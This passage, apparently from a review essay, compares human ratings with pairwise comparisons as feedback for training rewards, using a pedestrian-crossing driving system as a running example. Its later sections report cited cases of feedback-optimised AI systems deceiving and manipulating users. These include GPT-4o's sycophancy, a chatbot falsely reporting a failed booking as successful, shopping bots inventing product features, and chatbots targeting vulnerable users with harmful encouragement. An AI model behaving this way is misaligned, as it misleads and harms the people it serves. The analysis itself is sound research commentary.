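It is also hard to design a fair test of ratings against comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues gave every method the same number of answers, so a person using a comparison-based method would have had to watch twice as many clips as a person using R4, yet R4 still won. But the simulated rater gave ratings an advantage. It began with as many as 17 classes on some tasks and continued with about ten, and it never put a clip in the wrong one. A rating with ten equally used classes carries 3.3 bits of information, more than three times the maximum for a comparison.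 The people in their human study were less consistent and used only between six and seven classes on average.

R4 also used its own schedule for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips. Kharyal and colleagues tested whether these additions explained R4's lead. On two of three tasks, R4 did about as well without them, and the other methods did no better when they adopted R4's schedule, so the additions are probably not the main reason.

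Kharyal and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of trajectories matched the true reward's, where 1 means perfect agreement. R4 scored highest on Walker's walking task (0.72, with QPA next at 0.65) and on Humanoid. On Cheetah it scored 0.60, while the three comparison-based methods scored between 0.81 and 0.88, yet the agent trained with R4 ran faster than theirs. Each method was scored on trajectories from its own training, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the reward with the most accurate ranking does not always produce the best agent.

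In 2025, Metz and colleagues widened the test to six forms of simulated feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations, in ten environments. They found that forms other than comparisons could also produce good reward models. Programs again gave the feedback, so the results don't show which form people give most accurately.

Of these robot experiments, only White and colleagues' study of 20 novices collected both ratings and comparisons from the same people, and it was too small to show which of the two trains better agents.

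### People judging language systems

Language researchers have collected more human ratings and comparisons. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler asked people to judge machine translations, either on a five-point scale or by choosing the better of two. People agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about equally well with both methods. The most reliable judgements were ratings standardised for each rater. A reward model learned more easily from ratings, and one trained on ratings of just 800 translations noticeably improved the translation system.

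This is some of the best evidence for ratings, since they came from real people and the researchers used them to train a system. It also supports correcting for differences in how people use the scale, because the raw ratings were less reliable than the corrected ones. But the translation systems of 2018 made obvious mistakes, which are probably easier to rate than the small differences between good answers from a modern system.

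In 2024, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected both ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same pairs of answers from language models. The preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI judges. Ties could account for part of this, because two answers can both deserve a 6 while one is still slightly better. People also seemed to use different criteria, as they tended to give higher ratings to answers packed with information but put more weight on accuracy when comparing.

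In the final test, systems trained on comparisons did better than systems trained on ratings when the judges compared answers, but not when they rated them. A researcher can therefore unintentionally favour one form of feedback by using it again for the evaluation. White and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by scoring their agents on a known true reward, but no such reward is available for how safe a car feels.

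If Bansal and colleagues' result carries over to driving, a pedestrian might give a high rating to a car that stops early but choose a different car in a direct comparison. Collecting more answers would not resolve the disagreement, because ratings and comparisons would be measuring different things.

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, published by the chip company NVIDIA later in 2024, reported a more closely matched test. NVIDIA's researchers already had ratings for pairs of answers, and they collected comparisons for the same pairs. Neither form of data had a decisive advantage. Their best reward model was trained first on ratings and then on comparisons. It scored 94.1 out of 100 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, and led the public ranking at the time. Because RewardBench consists of comparisons, the score does not measure whether the model had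 also learned from the ratings which answers were good enough.

### Grading the comparison

In the NVIDIA comparisons, raters also recorded how much better one answer was. Nils Wilde and colleagues had studied this middle ground between ratings and plain comparisons with robots in 2021, using raters who moved a slider between "strongly prefer A" and "strongly prefer B". According to Kharyal and colleagues, these graded comparisons did better than plain ones.

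One simple way to use a slider is to treat its position as the probability that A is better. If the rater sets it at 0.8, the loss under the Bradley-Terry formula is lowest when the return of A exceeds that of B by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A setting of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.94. A plain answer of "A" does not specify a gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The size of the gap then has to be inferred from how often people disagree or from comparisons with other clips.

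Even when two clips are close in quality, a numerical judgement of the difference between them is worth about 1.57 plain comparisons with the same error, by the same large-sample calculation as before. The advantage grows when the clips are further apart, because the results of plain comparisons become predictable. A slider with five positions can convey at most 2.32 bits, the same as a five-point rating.

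However, sliders bring back some of the differences in how people use a scale. The reward model would learn larger gaps from someone who often moves the slider to its ends than from someone who rarely does. A rater's generosity or strictness would no longer matter in the way it does with ratings, because judging both drives safer doesn't change the difference between them.

More recent work has focused on fitting such grades properly. A 2025 study by Shang Liu and colleagues on reward models for language systems, cited by Kharyal and colleagues, extends the Bradley-Terry model to answers such as "slightly better" or "tied". It shows that finer grades help the reward model learn, assuming people's grades are right on average. One way to relax that assumption is to apply the cumulative-link model to the difference between two returns instead of a single return, estimating the cut-points between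 grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" from the data and treating a tie as another grade.

### Ratings first, comparisons later

Like Fox and Ludvig, White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and using comparisons later. A count of the answers needed to rank a set of clips supports this approach. Ranking 100 clips takes at least 525 error-free comparisons. If a rater first sorts them into five equal classes, ranking the clips within those classes takes at least 306 comparisons. Including the 100 initial ratings, the minimum falls from 525 answers to 406, and the number of clips watched falls from 1,050 to 712.

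Another reason to switch from ratings to comparisons during training is that the agent improves. Early clips range from terrible to passable, so ratings can spread across the scale. Later, most clips may belong in the top class. If a rater with three classes puts 90% of the clips in the highest and 5% in each of the others, a rating carries at most 0.57 bits of information on average. White and colleagues note that such an imbalance can also harm reward model training. Comparisons can still distinguish clips within the top class.

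But late comparisons are difficult because both clips are good. If the rater picks the better one only 73% of the time, each answer provides just 0.16 bits, less than many of the ratings it replaces. Adding new classes at the top of the scale, as R4 allows, might work as well as switching to comparisons. The right moment to switch depends on how reliably people can see the remaining differences. A designer could test this by collecting both ratings and comparisons for a while and checking which better predicts the answers to new questions.

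White and colleagues left the two-stage scheme to future work. The NVIDIA reward model is the closest thing to a test of it with human judgements, since it learned from ratings first and comparisons second, but its researchers had collected all the ratings and comparisons in advance. When an agent learns as people judge it, the early ratings also determine which behaviour it tries next, and so which clips people can compare. If those ratings lead a car towards stopping for everyone, the later comparisons will mostly be between cars that stop, and may never include one that slows down smoothly and lets the pedestrian pass.

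## What happens when an agent is optimised for ratings

An agent trained on ratings learns to behave in ways that people rate highly. This usually means behaving better, but people can only rate what they notice, and they sometimes give higher ratings for things that don't benefit them. Optimising harder for ratings makes this worse, because the agent becomes more likely to find behaviour that people like but that serves them badly.

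### Felt safety and actual safety

Fox and Ludvig's participants rated how safe the car seemed, not how likely it was to hit someone. A car could slow down early, stop well short of pedestrians and wait, but fail to detect one pedestrian in 10,000 and drive straight on. Almost everyone who encountered this car would rate it +3. An experiment with 6,200 encounters, as many as Fox and Ludvig ran, would have a 54% chance of including no collisions.

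A second car has perfect sensors and brakes, and passes pedestrians at full speed with half a metre to spare. It never hits anyone, but most people would rate it −3, so it does worse than the first car on ratings and better on collision statistics. A car like this could easily occur in Fox and Ludvig's simulator, where the car can stop dead from one step to the next, so a frightening approach may involve little danger.

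How safe people feel matters in its own right, since frightened people may avoid a street even if nobody gets hurt there. It can also affect the risk of a collision, because a pedestrian who trusts the first car has less reason to look before stepping out.

Fox and Ludvig say that people's judgements fully represent the underlying problem rather than substituting for some other reward, so a car that people rate as safe has succeeded. They also warn that judgements may not match people's true interests, and that their method finds only the reward that best fits the judgements. These positions are compatible if they apply to different things. A pedestrian is the best authority on whether a drive felt safe, but can't tell from one encounter how often the car's sensors fail. Ratings can therefore define success at making people feel safe, but not at avoiding collisions.

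### The same driving with a different label

Ratings can also change when the driving stays the same. In *Autonomy bias*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight short clips of cars meeting pedestrians at crossings without traffic lights. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers picked four at random for each participant and said they were self-driving. Participants rated how far the car gave way, how comfortable the pedestrian felt and how low the risk of injury was.

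The analysis covered the 1,091 people who apparently believed the deception. On a scale from −10 to 10, the "self-driving" label lowered comfort ratings by an average of 0.45 points and safety ratings by 0.20. To make up for the lost comfort, a self-driving car would have to leave an extra 0.4 seconds between one road user leaving the point where their paths cross and the other reaching it.

People varied widely around the average. Gill and colleagues estimate that self-driving cars would have to allow 3.7 extra seconds for 85% of the population to feel as comfortable as they would with a human driver. This figure is probably too high, because each person's bias was estimated from eight ratings, and random errors in those estimates exaggerate the spread. Only 13.5% of participants had a comfort bias that differed significantly from zero, and about 5% would have done so by chance. Participants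 also judged how other people in a video felt, rather than crossing the road themselves.

The bias is an error if the ratings are meant to measure collision risk, because the driving was the same. But if they are meant to measure how safe people feel, the bias is part of the experience, and a car that gives nervous people more room is doing what those people want.

The bias becomes a problem when the agent or its designer can raise ratings without improving the driving. For example, a company could remove the "self-driving" sign from its cars. Gill and colleagues also cite research in which people felt safer when a car signalled that it had detected them. An agent that controlled such a signal could learn to switch it on for everyone, including people its sensors had missed.

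### A learned reward that stopped tracking the outcome

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study of driving ethics, reports a case in which the learned reward levelled off during training while the outcome it was supposed to improve kept getting worse. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios in which braking can't prevent a crash and the car has to continue, swerve left or swerve right. By their utilitarian rule, the correct action is the one that injures the fewest pedestrians.

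The human feedback consisted of pairwise comparisons, not ratings. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, chose the more ethical drive in each pair, and the researchers fitted a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Training weighted the learned reward at 0.7 and a hand-written safety reward at 0.3. The resulting agent chose the utilitarian action in 42.5% of test scenarios, while an agent trained without human feedback peaked at 90.3%.

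Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent faithfully learned this preference. But the agent sometimes swerved right and never left, although left was the correct action in half of the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or inaction doesn't obviously explain this difference, whereas a badly fitted reward model could. The researchers attribute the falling outcome to overfitting in one place, but deny in another that the behaviour came from a failure of the model.

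The control experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its rule was that the car should always continue straight ahead, and an agent could succeed at that while ignoring the scenario. The 90.3% is also hard to compare with the 42.5%, because it is a peak and can't be a score on the 40 test scenarios, where every score is a multiple of 2.5%.

The reward model may therefore have estimated the raters' preferences inaccurately, or the raters may have disagreed with the utilitarian rule. More comparisons could correct an inaccurate estimate but not a disagreement with the rule.

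### Thumbs-up as a reward

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a two-point rating that OpenAI collects from ordinary ChatGPT users. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed ChatGPT's memory and the freshness of its data. The company's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified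 the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said more simply that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a more definite cause. It reports that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the article also describes the March version that OpenAI restored as sycophantic, so the reward signal added in April can't be the only cause of the sycophancy. Neither OpenAI nor the journalists report a test of the same model trained with and without the thumbs data, so the data's contribution remains unknown.

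Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

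### Changing only the weight of user feedback

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot and randomly assigned real users to them, the kind of comparison missing from the GPT-4o case. The versions differed only in the weight of one reward, the predicted probability that a user would give a reply a heart emoji, called a "Love" reaction.

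| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users had often given hearts to messages that ended a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished talking. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues say in their summary that training maintained helpfulness, but their own helpfulness score fell by 16%.

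The reward model had predicted the reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions, and these reactions rose when the researchers trained on it. The problem was that a Love reaction could mean "thank you, goodbye" as well as "that was useful", and collecting more reactions would not have removed that ambiguity.

Hearts are also much rarer than the ratings collected in an experiment where everyone has to answer. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the 28% increase meant roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The users who sent them may not be typical.

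### Problems that comparisons share, and problems they avoid

Any learned reward can contain mistakes that an agent exploits, and people who compare behaviours can miss the same things as people who rate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on comparisons made by a language model standing in for customers. One chatbot learned to claim falsely that televisions had a feature the customer needed. As training continued, satisfaction on a five-point scale rose while the actual value of the purchases fell.

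An agent optimised for ratings has many opportunities to influence the rater, though this problem also arises with other kinds of feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

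In another test, simulated users described harmful urges, such as the urge to take drugs, and only 2% of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these urges. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers had written the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to recognise than real people would be. The test shows that such targeting can develop, but it doesn't measure how often it would. An average rating would not reveal it, because the users who received the harmful advice were satisfied.

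Some kinds of influence cancel out in a comparison. If a friendly message puts a pedestrian in a good mood and adds one point to their rating of every drive, their choice between two drives stays the same. The influence doesn't cancel out if only one of the drives includes the message.

Lowered standards affect ratings in a similar way. A rater who has got used to poor driving may give +1 to a drive that is worse than one they rated −1 at the start, and a reward model fitted to both ratings would learn to score the worse drive higher. The rater would probably notice the mistake if they compared recordings of the two drives.

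The scale's upper limit causes a different problem. Suppose everyone gives the maximum rating, +3, to a car that passes three metres away and to one that passes five metres away. The ratings provide no reason to keep the larger distance, so if the reward also favours speed, training may move the car as close as it can go without losing the +3. Comparisons could still record that people prefer five metres.

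However, a designer can also use the ceiling as protection. If the reward model predicts a rating of 10 for some strange manoeuvre on a scale that ends at 3, the prediction must be wrong. Capping predicted ratings at 3 removes the agent's incentive to seek higher predictions, but it also removes any reward for real improvements above that point.

### Constraints outside the ratings

The crossing system penalises collisions separately, so the ratings can't remove that penalty, but it must be large enough to outweigh the other rewards. With positive exponents, the reward at each step lies between −3 and 0, and an episode lasts at most 641 steps, so a drive without a collision can't lose more than 1,923 points. If later rewards count in full, a penalty of 2,000 makes any drive that ends in a collision worse than any drive that doesn't, whichever positive exponents are learned from the ratings.

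But a one-in-10,000 risk of that penalty lowers the expected score by only 0.2 points. A single step at full speed halfway along the road loses 0.5 points, so the car could accept the risk to arrive one step earlier. An infinite penalty would rule out every action with any risk, so on a real road the car might not be able to move. The designer can avoid both problems by setting a maximum collision rate and testing it separately.

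Han and colleagues suggest a constraint for their chatbot too. They had applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward didn't directly discourage needless goodbyes on the prompts used for the Love reward. They propose training for Love reactions only if the helpfulness score stays high. This should work for problems that lower the helpfulness score but not for others, just as a collision penalty doesn't discourage driving that frightens people without hitting them.

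### Fresh raters and delayed ratings

Ratings from people new to the agent can show whether earlier raters had lowered their standards. For the crossing, new participants could rate the plain car and the latest car in random order. New raters don't help when everyone has the same weakness, as happened when test users liked the GPT-4o update.

Delaying the rating helps if people learn something in the meantime. In a study by Liang and colleagues, 200 people shopped with one of two chatbots. The researchers had trained one on judgements made straight after the conversation and the other on judgements made after a simulated outcome. Participants rated their chatbot before and again after finding out whether their purchase met their needs.

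| Training | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Judgements after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so they could not have shown which chatbot was misleading people. The study made the outcome unusually clear, because the researchers gave participants a requirement and then told them whether the product met it. But a pedestrian who crossed safely doesn't find out how close the car came to not detecting them. A designer could show them a replay that marks when the car detected them. Someone who gave +3 might change their mind on learning that the car had stopped for a parked van rather than for them.

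OpenAI responded to the sycophancy by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That alone isn't enough, because people can return every day to a chatbot that flatters them.

### Outcome checks and a limited set of rewards

A designer can also measure outcomes that training doesn't reward, such as near misses or the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. These checks have to test for the specific problem. The manipulative chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

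Checking outcomes is easier for Fox and Ludvig's system because it has only 125 policies, all trained in advance. If a policy completes 30,000 independent simulated encounters without a collision, the designer can be 95% confident that it collides in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. Testing all 125 policies this way would take 3.75 million encounters, which is feasible in a simulator that can run without graphics. The result would apply to real streets only to the extent that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

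Because ratings are used only to choose among finished policies, no car can learn during a session how to influence the person rating it. Chance can still make a policy look better than it is. If all 125 policies were equally good and each received 50 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.9, the highest average would be about 0.3 points above the true value. The designer should therefore retest the winning policy with new raters.

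The small set also rules out some improvements. For example, none of the 125 rewards encourages the agent to keep further from pedestrians. Adding a distance term would increase the number of policies to 625, and testing them to the same standard would take 18.75 million encounters.
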